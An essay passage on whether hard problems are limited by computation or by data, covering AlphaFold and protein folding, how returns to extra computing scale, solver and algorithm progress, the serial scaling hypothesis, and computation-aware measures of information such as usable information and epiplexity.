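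AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of these structures. Its main test was CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores from 0 to 100 reflect how closely a prediction matches the measured positions. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 in 2020 was 92.4. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes this more loosely as almost 90 percent accuracy, compared with at most 60 percent for earlier systems.

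| Method | What the agent needs | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on Anton | Sequence and a formula for the forces | About two months for one millisecond | Within 2 ångströms for eight of twelve small proteins, with the folding route |
| Laboratory measurement | A purified sample | Months or years, and roughly $100,000 | The standard for judging the others, usually without the route |
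| AlphaFold 2 | Sequence, related sequences and a trained network | Usually minutes to hours on a graphics processor | Median CASP14 score of 92.4, without the route |

The cost of running one AlphaFold prediction does not include the cost of training the model or measuring the protein structures it learned from. Replacing 170,000 structures at 100,000 dollars each would cost 17 billion dollars. Researchers had already paid for them for other reasons, and each new prediction can reuse them.

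### How related sequences reveal which parts touch

Many proteins have relatives in other species, which have different sequences but nearly the same shape. Suppose that amino acids 12 and 47 touch in the folded protein, and that number 12 has a positive charge and number 47 a negative one. If a mutation makes number 12 negative as well, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes number 47 positive can repair the damage. A collection of related sequences will therefore contain either pairing of opposite charges at these positions, but rarely two charges of the same sign.

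It can therefore line up thousands of related sequences and look for positions that change together. Simple correlation produces false contacts, though. If 12 touches 47, and 47 touches 90, then 12 and 90 may also change together. Around 2010, researchers began to deal with this by fitting all the pairs at once:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big)$$

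Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ describes how common each kind is there, and the direct term Jᵢⱼ describes which kinds tend to occur together at positions i and j. The links from 12 to 47 and from 47 to 90 can account for the correlation between 12 and 90, so the direct term for that pair can stay near zero. Pairs with large direct terms are likely to touch. A chain of 150 amino acids has 11,175 pairs, so the fit needs a great many sequences.

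Knowing the contacts lets the agent skip most of the search, just as someone who knows enough of the distances between towns can draw the map without trying every arrangement. AlphaFold 2 was trained on measured structures to predict a protein's shape from patterns in the aligned sequences, so it doesn't need a separate fit for each protein.

### Were natural proteins easy all along?

One explanation of AlphaFold's success is that evolution kept the proteins that fold easily, so the hard cases in the theorems rarely occur. Anfinsen thought that natural selection had produced stable folds, and Lindorff-Larsen's simulations support the idea of an easy route. In those simulations, the parts of a chain most likely to take their final form while the rest was unfolded also tended to settle first during folding, which is the kind of local guidance that Levinthal proposed.

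The protein that Snow and colleagues simulated was designed by humans and also folds within microseconds, so fast folding doesn't require evolution. Fast folders seem to have sequences that either natural selection or a designer picked out because they have a stable shape they can reach. Not every natural protein folds easily, since alpha-lytic protease depends on a helper.

This explains why proteins usually have a definite shape to predict, but not the sudden progress in 2020. Natural proteins folded just as easily in 1994, when CASP began and predictions were poor. A molecule's fast route to its shape is also little help to a programmer who can't calculate the forces accurately or needs months to simulate a millisecond.

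### How far stored measurements replaced computing

The amount of data AlphaFold 2 needs is better evidence that measurements replaced computation. "Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" (2021) reported that accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about thirty related sequences, and that more than about a hundred added only small gains. A perfect simulation would need only the protein's own sequence, not related ones. Related sequences are measurements too, because each one records changes that left the protein working.

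AlphaFold 2 also did well at CASP14 on proteins with no similar structure in the archive, with a median score of 87 in the hardest category, so it did more than look up old answers. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that the model could tell good candidate structures from bad ones even without related sequences. They suggest that it learned something like an energy function, and that the related sequences mainly help it find the right region to search. If so, the data mainly shortened the search, which is the part the hardness theorems concern.

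Computing still mattered. Training took around eleven days on 128 processor cores designed for machine learning. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) associates a tenfold increase in computing with a 6.7-point gain in folding scores. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at CASP17 in 2026 using both data and computing. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), which relies on the supercomputer centre's own account, reports that the team widened its evolutionary data, ran several prediction programs in parallel and selected among their results. The article gives rankings but no scores, so the size of the team's advantage is unclear.

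An agent with limited computing resources may be willing to pay 100,000 dollars to have a protein's structure measured in a laboratory, even if it could in principle have computed the shape from what it already knew. Once the structure is in the archive, others can use it to predict the shapes of different proteins.

### What a single structure leaves out

By August 2026 Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. AlphaFold was built to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, and Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that it had largely accomplished that task. A biologist may also want to know how the protein moves, how it folds, or what a mutation does to it.

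Proteins that switch between different folds are a clear test of how much AlphaFold depends on its training data. By one estimate, they make up between 0.5% and 4% of the proteins in the public archive, and they often switch when their surroundings change or another molecule binds to them. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues examined more than 280,000 predictions from versions of AlphaFold 2 and its successor, AlphaFold 3. The programs found both folds for 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in their training data. AlphaFold 2 got one right out of seven confirmed cases outside its training data. For these proteins, at least, AlphaFold often seems to depend on having the answer in its training data.

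Newer models predict motion better. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates thousands of possible shapes of a protein in an hour on one graphics processor and estimates how common each is. Its developers trained it on measured structures, stability measurements and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular simulation. They report free energy errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, enough to change the predicted ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five at room temperature. The model is useful for studying motion and many mutations, which often make the folded shape less stable without changing it much. But a collection of shapes doesn't show the order in which they occur or how long each change takes, so an agent that wants the folding route still needs a simulation or an experiment that follows the process.

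BioEmu relied more on step-by-step computing than AlphaFold appears to, because part of its training data came from simulations that someone had to run first. Later users benefit from those simulations without repeating them, provided their proteins are similar enough to the simulated ones for the results to carry over.

Proteins with few relatives remain a problem for methods that depend on alignments. The original ESMFold, from 2022, replaces the alignment with a language model that has learned patterns from millions of sequences. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that its successor, ESMFold2, has produced an atlas that greatly enlarges the known protein universe. The Scientist reports that another collaboration has added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes to AlphaFold's database. These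 additions increase coverage, but they are not evidence of accuracy on proteins with few relatives, for which the language model may have learned few useful patterns.

Suppose two agents want to predict the shape of such a protein. One runs a simulation with a good formula for the forces, so a computer ten times faster would give it the answer in a tenth of the time. The other uses AlphaFold 2. A faster computer would mostly give it the same poor prediction sooner, but a hundred related sequences from a sample of seawater might give it a good one. If both agents know the sequence, the surroundings and the physics, the problem is computation-limited for both under the two-gifts test. In practice, though, the first agent needs more computation and the second needs more data because of the methods they chose.

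## What each further unit of computing buys

A computer ten times faster runs a protein simulation in a tenth of the time, but it lets an agent that plans by brute force, with two options at each move, look only about three moves further ahead. Computation limits both tasks, but the amount they need grows at very different rates as the tasks get larger, so more computing helps them to very different degrees.

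### How far a doubling goes

Suppose an agent plans n moves ahead and has b options at each move. Examining every sequence takes about bⁿ steps, so with a budget of C steps the agent can reach a depth of

$$n = \log_b C = \frac{\log_2 C}{\log_2 b}.$$

Doubling the amount of computing, C, adds 1 to log₂ C, however large C already is, so it adds 1/log₂ b to the depth, where b is the number of options per move. With two options per move, a doubling lets the agent look one move further. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and log₂ 35 is about 5.1, so a doubling adds about 0.2 of a move. The agent has to double its computing about five times to look one move further.

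Each doubling also takes twice as many steps as the one before. An agent that has used a thousand steps needs another thousand for the next binary choice, while one that has used a trillion needs another trillion. The gain from one extra step is 1/(C ln b), which is inversely proportional to C, the number of steps already used.

If a problem of size n takes n³ steps, doubling C lets the agent handle a problem about 26% larger, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Weather models roughly follow this rule, since halving the grid spacing in three dimensions takes eight times the computing, as Thompson and colleagues note. A forecaster with twice the computing can shrink a spacing of 10 kilometres to about 7.9. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule took nearly 13,000 times as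 much computing.

By contrast, if there is no shortcut for repeatedly squaring a hundred-digit number, a machine that does twice as many rounds a second gets twice as far in the same time, and the last billion rounds take no more computing than the first billion. A second machine doesn't speed up the run, and only lets the agent run another starting number at the same time. For a cellular automaton, processors can share the cells of a row, but once every cell has its own processor, adding more doesn't speed up the run.

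These returns look large compared with those of brute-force search, but they help only if the agent can use a shorter run. If the agent needs the last digit after a trillion rounds, it can't use a shorter run.

When only one of N candidates is the solution and nothing indicates which, each check adds 1/N to the chance of having found it, so the chance after k checks is k/N. Once the solution is found, further checks add nothing. A password of a hundred random binary digits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities, and a machine that tries a billion a second has about one chance in 40 trillion of finding it within a year. A second year adds as much as the first, and a thousand machines have a thousand times the chance.

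| Problem | Steps needed | Twice the computing | A thousand times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with 2 options per move | 2ⁿ | 1 move further | 10 moves further |
| Plan with 35 options per move | 35ⁿ | 0.2 of a move further | 1.9 moves further |
| Calculation with cubic cost | n³ | 26% larger | 10 times larger |
| Run without a shortcut, faster processor | n | Twice as long | 1,000 times as long |
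| Run without a shortcut, more processors | n | No longer | No longer |
| One hidden solution among N | Up to N | Twice the chance | 1,000 times the chance, up to certainty |

### The most that physics allows

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. He starts from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast any physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can perform at most

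$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰. Lloyd applies the limit to all the matter close enough for its light to have reached us. If ρ is the density of matter, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe, that region has a volume of roughly c³t³ and an energy of ρc² per unit volume. Multiplying by the age gives

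$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx 10^{120}.$$

A brute-force search that used the whole universe from the beginning could cover about 400 binary choices, because log₂ of Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations is about 399. Lloyd ignores factors of ten or so, but a factor of ten adds only about three binary choices. With 35 options per move, the search would reach 77 moves, just short of a chess game in which each side makes forty.

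By comparison, *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* estimates that human-built computers had performed about 10³⁰ operations in less than a century, enough to check every combination of about 100 binary choices. Lloyd's own estimate, deliberately high, was 10³¹ operations for the two years before he wrote in 2001. Computers have done far more since, but even a millionfold increase adds only about twenty choices.

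Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search N candidates in about √N steps, which would raise the limit for search from 400 choices to 800. Steps that must run one after another have a much lower limit than 10¹²⁰. If no step can be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, only about 10⁶¹ steps could have run in sequence since the universe began.

These limits apply to a method, not to the problem it solves. The dynamic programming method for finding shortest tours takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n towns, so 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough for 381 towns. But it would run out of memory before 300 towns, since Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe can store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Using a different method, Cook and his colleagues proved that a tour of 81,998 Korean bars was the shortest possible, which took 44 years of processor time.

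### Tenfold computing in five fields

Most real programs mix search, simulation and rules of thumb, so their returns are hard to derive. Thompson and colleagues instead collected historical records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. On such a line, every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain in performance.

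| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change with tenfold computing | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points higher | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points higher | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Average temperature error | 22 | 0.33°F lower | 94% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points higher | 85% |
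| Protein folding | GDT_TS, the 0-to-100 score used at CASP | 5 | 6.7 points higher | 87% |

The chess programs date from 1957 to 2019. Their ratings come from games against people until 2006, and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. The temperature errors come from NOAA, the American weather agency, whose three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017.

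The evidence for protein folding is thin. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the CASP contests and could determine the computing power used in only five. One of the five is AlphaFold 2 and another is its predecessor, whose computing they estimated from a different model. Given their standard error, the true gain could plausibly be from 2 to 11 points. The oil result comes from a single company, because they dropped three others whose data were too few or implausible.

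A larger difficulty is that computing and algorithms improved together, and the fits include no separate measure of algorithm quality. If every tenfold increase in computing had come with better algorithms worth 100 Elo points, the fitted slope would still be 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, and the algorithms' effect would not appear in the unexplained 12% either. Weather forecasters also gained satellites and other instruments, so some of their improvement came from new data.

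Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, citing experiments that engineers run. NOAA, for example, can test whether a forecast improves when it gets two hours of computing instead of the usual one. They also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. Both arguments make it very likely that computing improves performance, but neither determines how much of the slope is due to it.

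The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed when it planned the hardware. Computing power in chess grew by an average of 38% a year. At the team's rate, that growth would account for about 28 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year, leaving about a quarter for better algorithms and everything else. This estimate is rough because the team's figure was for one design, and algorithms may matter more over a longer period. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level years later, using far more computing power.

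The straight lines also can't continue indefinitely. If they did, nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring the three-day temperature error down to zero, which chaos and imperfect measurements rule out, and BP's success rate would eventually go above 100%.

### What 242 rating points are worth

Every tenfold increase in computing adds about the same number of Elo points, so returns seem to diminish steeply. But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

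$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half a win. The odds of winning are therefore 10 to the power d/400, if one ignores draws. A lead of 242 points gives odds of about 4 to 1, or an expected score of 80%.

Together with the fitted line, this implies that the odds grow as about the 0.6 power of computing, or fourfold with each tenfold increase. A program that starts level with a fixed opponent would score 80% with ten times the computing, 94% with a hundred times and 98.5% with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of rating points, but the gain in games won per hundred falls from 30 to 14 to 4.

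On all these measures, each further *unit* of computing adds less than the one before. This can change if the agent values something else. Suppose it gets a prize only for winning most of a match of a hundred games, again with no draws. If its expected score is 40% per game, it has about a 2% chance of the prize. About four times as much computing would raise its rating by only about 140 points and its expected score to 60%, but would raise its chance of the prize to 97%. Returns therefore increase sharply over that range.

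The same problem can therefore have diminishing, constant or increasing returns, depending on what the agent values. A three-day forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate may matter very little to most people, but a great deal to a fruit grower on a night near freezing.

### Old programs on new machines

A better algorithm can increase what each doubling of computing adds. An algorithm that does the same search fifty times faster gives the agent a one-time gain of log₂ 50, or between five and six binary choices. If it lowers the base of the exponential, the agent also gains more from every later doubling. Trying all assignments of a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Timon Hertli proved in 2011 that a known randomised method needs only about 1.308ⁿ. With a trillion steps, the agent can therefore handle about a hundred variables in the worst case instead of forty,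 and each doubling adds 2.6 variables instead of one.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured two decades of such progress on mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some quantities must be whole numbers. Finding the shortest tour is one example, since a traveller can't use half a link. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, and for each problem they used the time of the fastest solver from each generation.

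On the 105 problems that both generations of solvers finished within a day, the new solvers were about fifty times faster on average. Tests on an old Pentium III suggested that hardware had become about twenty times faster, for a combined speed-up of about a thousand. But the average leaves out the largest gains. A standard collection of 240 problems included 149 that no old solver could finish in 24 hours on the modern computer, but that the new solvers typically finished in under two minutes.

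Running the old solvers for a day instead of two hours solved only 14 more problems. Koch and colleagues conclude that a faster machine mostly speeds up the solving of problems that are already solvable, and that making many more problems solvable takes better algorithms. Most of the new methods reduce the number of subproblems the solver has to examine. For one problem, the number fell from 687,056 to 915, which, together with newer hardware, cut the solving time from almost seven minutes to 0.03 seconds.

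The average of fifty depends on how one counts unsolved problems. If Koch and colleagues had treated every unsolved problem as finished at the time limit, the average would have been 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a one-day limit. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers on these public collections, which probably makes the solvers look better than they are. Five problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved.

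Other estimates vary widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up of integer-programming solvers between 1991 and 2015 from software alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a speed-up of a thousand to a million times since the early 2000s from software and hardware together, so the combined figure from Koch and colleagues is at the low end. The larger numbers warrant some caution. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a well-known benchmark of progress in linear programming was designed and analysed by the head of a solver company, who had a reason to show large gains.

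In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers for logical formulas on old and new computers, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the number of formulas that at least one of three solvers from each period solved.

| | Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | Solvers from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 87 | 124 |
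| Computer from 2019 | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of hardware improvements and twenty years of algorithm improvements each raised the number of formulas solved by 37. Together they raised it by 111, well above the sum of 74. The value of a faster computer therefore depended on the program running on it. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 formulas on the 1999 machine and 76 on the 2019 one, while the winner of a 2019 competition went from 77 to 195.

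The exact tie is partly luck. When solvers are compared individually, the new ones on the old machine did slightly better than the old ones on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues also had to choose formulas that weren't hopeless for old programs or old hardware, and they warn that the result may not carry over to other collections of formulas.

### Algorithms found by AI systems

Programs can now search for better algorithms too. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts with a working program and a test that scores it. A language model proposes changes, and the system runs and scores the new versions, then adds the best ones to the pool it draws on for the next round (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

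AlphaEvolve's best-known results concern multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

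Saving one multiplication in 49 helps more with large tables, because a program can divide them into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, divide each block the same way, and save at every level. The number of multiplications for n × n tables then grows as n to the power log₄ 48, about 2.792, instead of Strassen's 2.807. For tables 4,096 entries wide, the saving over six levels is about 12%. But doubling the computing lets the agent handle tables 28.2% wider instead of 28.0%, so the gain from each doubling hardly changes.

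Mathematicians had already proved that much lower exponents are possible, around 2.37, but with methods that save work only on impossibly large tables. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a further improvement to this theoretical bound. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searches for the bound, and each version took about five hours to run on one graphics processor. A separate program then checked the result using exact fractions, so that rounding errors could not produce a false record.

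Such a search has to be run only once, and everyone can use the resulting algorithm afterwards, as with the stored protein structures. *FormuEvo* (2026) applies a similar process to integer programming, searching for ways to write a problem that make it easier for existing solvers. But the approach needs a test that can score each candidate quickly. Rule 30 has one, since an agent could compare any proposed shortcut with the billion centre cells already known. If no shortcut exists, the computing used to look for one is wasted.

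### Where more processors don't help

Koch and colleagues note that chip makers now increase computing power mainly by adding processors that work in parallel, while the best new algorithms leave fewer subproblems to share among them. Of the 13 hardest problems that took the new solvers more than half an hour to finish, four were solved faster on one processor than on eight.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the general limit in 1967. If a share s of the work has to run serially and p processors divide the rest, the job speeds up by a factor of

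$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/p}.$$

If 5% of the work is serial, a hundred processors make the job about 17 times faster and a thousand make it about 19.6 times faster. The speedup stays below 20 however many processors are added. In an irreducible run, the serial fraction s is close to 1, so the agent gains almost nothing from more processors.

Serial speed has improved much more slowly than total computing power. Koch and colleagues measured a twentyfold hardware gain over about two decades, which would cut the time for the trillion squarings from 32 years to 19 months. NOAA's total computing power grew by about half each year, or several thousandfold over twenty years.

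In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that progress in machine learning on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, requires more serial steps and not just more parallel computing. They call a problem *inherently serial* if it has no fast parallel method of the kind that Rule 90 has and Rule 110 probably lacks. Their argument assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, as does the hardness result for Rule 110.

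The hypothesis bears on language models because most of them are *transformers*, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. One pass through the network performs a fixed number of rounds, however long the question is. The model adds serial computing when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four sets of mathematics problems in which one long chain of reasoning consistently did better than a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total length. On a set of graduate-level science questions, voting eventually stopped helping, but longer reasoning continued to help until the model reached its length limit.

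In another cited experiment, a network with 8 layers of 256 units learned to control a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, so doubling the depth helped more than making the network sixteen times wider.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, because a majority vote is a weak way to use parallel computing. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. But an agent that can check answers with little computing needs only one attempt to be right. Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer, and five hundred have a 99% chance. Parallel attempts can therefore be a very good use of computing for puzzles, proofs and programs with good tests.

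Liu and colleagues write that finding the state of a cell in Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. This also goes further than the theory supports, because P-completeness is a weaker property than irreducibility. They acknowledge that their arguments concern the hardest cases, so a parallel method may work on most cases in practice, and a parallel approximation may be good enough. They suggest replacing serial problems with coarser ones where possible, much as coarse-graining does for cellular automata.

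Where neither works, the agent needs faster processors, and the usual hardware is poorly suited to the task. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes training a model that must process its data in order. Its developers found little besides reducing overhead that would shorten the running time for a sequence of a given length.

The hypothesis doesn't cover problems in which the computing needed grows exponentially with the size of the input. For these, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the total amount of computing matters more than how much of it is serial.

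## The case that unperformed computation is missing information

An agent that can't carry out the trillion squarings gives each possible last digit a probability of one in ten. If someone with a faster machine tells it the digit, its predictions change exactly as they would if it had learned the result of rolling a ten-sided die. This suggests an argument for treating the two cases alike. Information for an agent is whatever changes its predictions, and a finished calculation changes them, so a calculation the agent hasn't done is information it lacks.

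The two-gifts test still separates the digit from the die, because unlimited computation would reveal only the digit. But no real agent will ever have unlimited computation, so someone who favours this argument can accept the test and reply that no bounded agent could detect the difference. For some problems, that reply is provably correct under an assumption that most cryptographers accept.

### Why a calculation adds no information in Shannon's theory

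Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 measures information by surprise. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a roll of a ten-sided die about 3.3. The *entropy* of a source is the average surprise of its outcomes:

$$H(X) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The trillion squarings can end in only one digit, which therefore has probability one and entropy zero.

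The *data processing inequality* extends this to data about an uncertain world. Let W be something the agent wants to know, X its data, and Y anything it computes from X. The *mutual information* I(X;W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the entropy of W. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

For example, a doctor who converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius learns nothing more about the patient, and she may lose information if she rounds the result. The inequality holds no matter how long the calculation is.

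In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that Shannon's theory fits badly with what computers do. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. The rules and the learning method are simple to describe, so in Shannon's theory the trained network, which takes up megabytes, contains almost no new information. Finzi and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

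### Information that an agent can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already dropped that assumption. Their version starts with a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the agent is able to use. The entropy of Y given X becomes the lowest average surprise that any method f in the set achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal V} E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f(Y\mid X)}\right]$$

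The *usable information* in X is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces the lowest average surprise these methods can achieve.

One of their examples is an army that intercepts encrypted messages about its opponent's plans. Suppose the messages reveal which of eight towns the opponent will attack. If only one key turns them into readable text, they carry all three bits in Shannon's sense. For an army that can't break the code, the usable information is zero. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text raises its usable information. Decryption is only a calculation on messages the army already had, so the data processing inequality fails for usable information. The inequality holds if 𝒱 contains every possible function, because usable information then equals Shannon information.

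Codes are an extreme case. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's internal data can also contain a lot of information about something but little usable information, if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form.

The amount of usable information depends on which methods are in the set. Finzi and colleagues also object that Xu's definition limits how long an agent takes to use a method but not how long it takes to find one. So the set could include a fast decryption program with the right key written into it, even if nobody could find that key in a million years.

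### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues instead describe data in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data, and the second is the surprise that remains when one uses those probabilities. Of all programs that run within T steps, they take the one with the smallest total:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + E\Big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\Big] \Big\}$$

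Here |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program P* is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure an observer with that much time can learn. The average surprise that remains is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the data are to that observer.

A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to all strings, but their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both. English text is high in both, because a good predictor needs a long program to cover grammar and many facts, and it still can't predict every word.

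The main theorem concerns *pseudorandom generators*. These are fast, deterministic programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage. If the seed has k bits, the output has n bits and the advantage is at most ε(k), then the time-bounded entropy of the output for polynomial-time observers satisfies

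$$n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{poly}} \le n + c,$$

where c is a constant. The epiplexity is at most c + nε(k), so there is almost nothing to learn.

Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds. But its time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits, so for an observer with limited computing time, the deterministic program has added more than 999,000 bits of unpredictability.

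The proof shows that a fast program that predicted the generator's outputs well could also distinguish them from coin tosses. Suppose a fast program saves at least ten bits on certain strings, meaning that it gives each of them at least 2¹⁰ times the probability it would have if all strings were equally likely. Probabilities add up to one, so at most one string in 2¹⁰ can get this much, and coin tosses produce such a string less than once in a thousand times. If the generator produced such strings noticeably more often, the program would provide a fast test for distinguishing the generator's outputs from coin tosses, which the definition of a generator rules out. The same argument works for any number of bits, and adding up the cases shows that a fast program can save at most about one bit on average, plus the small term nε(k).

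Secret messages show what this means for the two-gifts test. Suppose a general encrypts a million-bit message by XORing each bit with a coin toss that only she and the recipient know. Every message of that length is compatible with what an eavesdropper intercepts, so the eavesdropper's problem is information-limited. If she uses the generator's output instead of coin tosses, almost certainly only one of the 2²⁵⁶ seeds turns the intercepted text into readable English, so the data fix the message and the problem is computation-limited. But a polynomial-time eavesdropper does no better than before and can't tell which method the general used, because that would require a fast test for distinguishing the generator's output from coin tosses.

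This result depends on the unproved assumption that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Without them there are no pseudorandom generators, and if P equals NP, there are no one-way functions. The theorem also describes what happens as seeds get longer. For a fixed 256-bit seed, trying all 10⁷⁷ possibilities counts as a constant amount of work, so the million-bit example illustrates the theorem but doesn't strictly follow from it.

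The eavesdropper also lacks a fact, the 256-bit seed, which would let it read the message in a fraction of a second. With Rule 30 or the trillion squarings, the agent already knows the start, so the theorem doesn't apply. The definition still covers both cases if one measures the entropy of the result *given* that start.

A more general objection is that all these quantities depend on the chosen time limit. The colour of Rule 30's millionth centre cell has zero entropy for a machine that can perform 10¹² cell updates and, as far as anyone knows, one bit for a machine that can perform far fewer. Shannon's entropy also depends on the observer, since the coin under the cup carries one bit for someone who hasn't looked and none for someone who has. But what an observer has seen is a fact about that observer, whereas whoever does the measuring partly chooses the time limit, because most agents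 could run their computers for longer.

### What language models learned from cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the case in which the agent knows the starting row. They trained small language models to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under every rule, the first row determines the later one, so the later row's Shannon entropy given the first is zero.

| Rule | What the rule does | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
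|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Moves the row one place to the right and swaps black and white | Low | Low | Quickly reached the best possible predictions |
| 30 | Produces a random-looking pattern | As high as possible | Almost none | Made no progress |
| 54 | Produces moving structures that collide | Medium | High | Kept improving slowly |

For these models, Rule 30's output was as unpredictable as coin tosses, although they had all the information needed to compute it. But the experiment is weaker evidence about time limits than it seems. Running Rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, which a laptop can do in well under a millisecond. Even the smallest network in the experiment, with one layer 16 units wide, does several hundred thousand arithmetic operations per row. A short ordinary program could therefore have predicted Rule 30 perfectly with less computation. The paper's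 definition of time-bounded entropy covers all programs that run within the limit, so the entropy here should be close to zero.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't search all programs and that their estimates cover only neural networks. They expect the resulting errors to be small in most cases, but for Rule 30 the error seems to be nearly the whole measured amount. They measured something closer to usable information, where the allowed methods are networks of this kind. That quantity still matters to an agent that must predict with such a network.

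Another experiment combined missing facts with missing computation. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the result of running Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, but hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h from 0 to 5. The models produced the final row one cell at a time, and could use the cells already revealed to work out which values the hidden cells could have. With enough training, their average surprise fell to h bits, exactly the amount due to the hidden cells. But the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the models learned to check all 2ʰ possibilities.

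Before training was complete, a model's score combined surprise from the hidden cells with surprise from computation it hadn't learned to do. The experimenters could separate the two because they knew h, but an agent in the model's position would know only that it had predicted poorly. If it computed more and its score didn't improve, it couldn't tell whether it had reached the limit of its data or needed to search for much longer.

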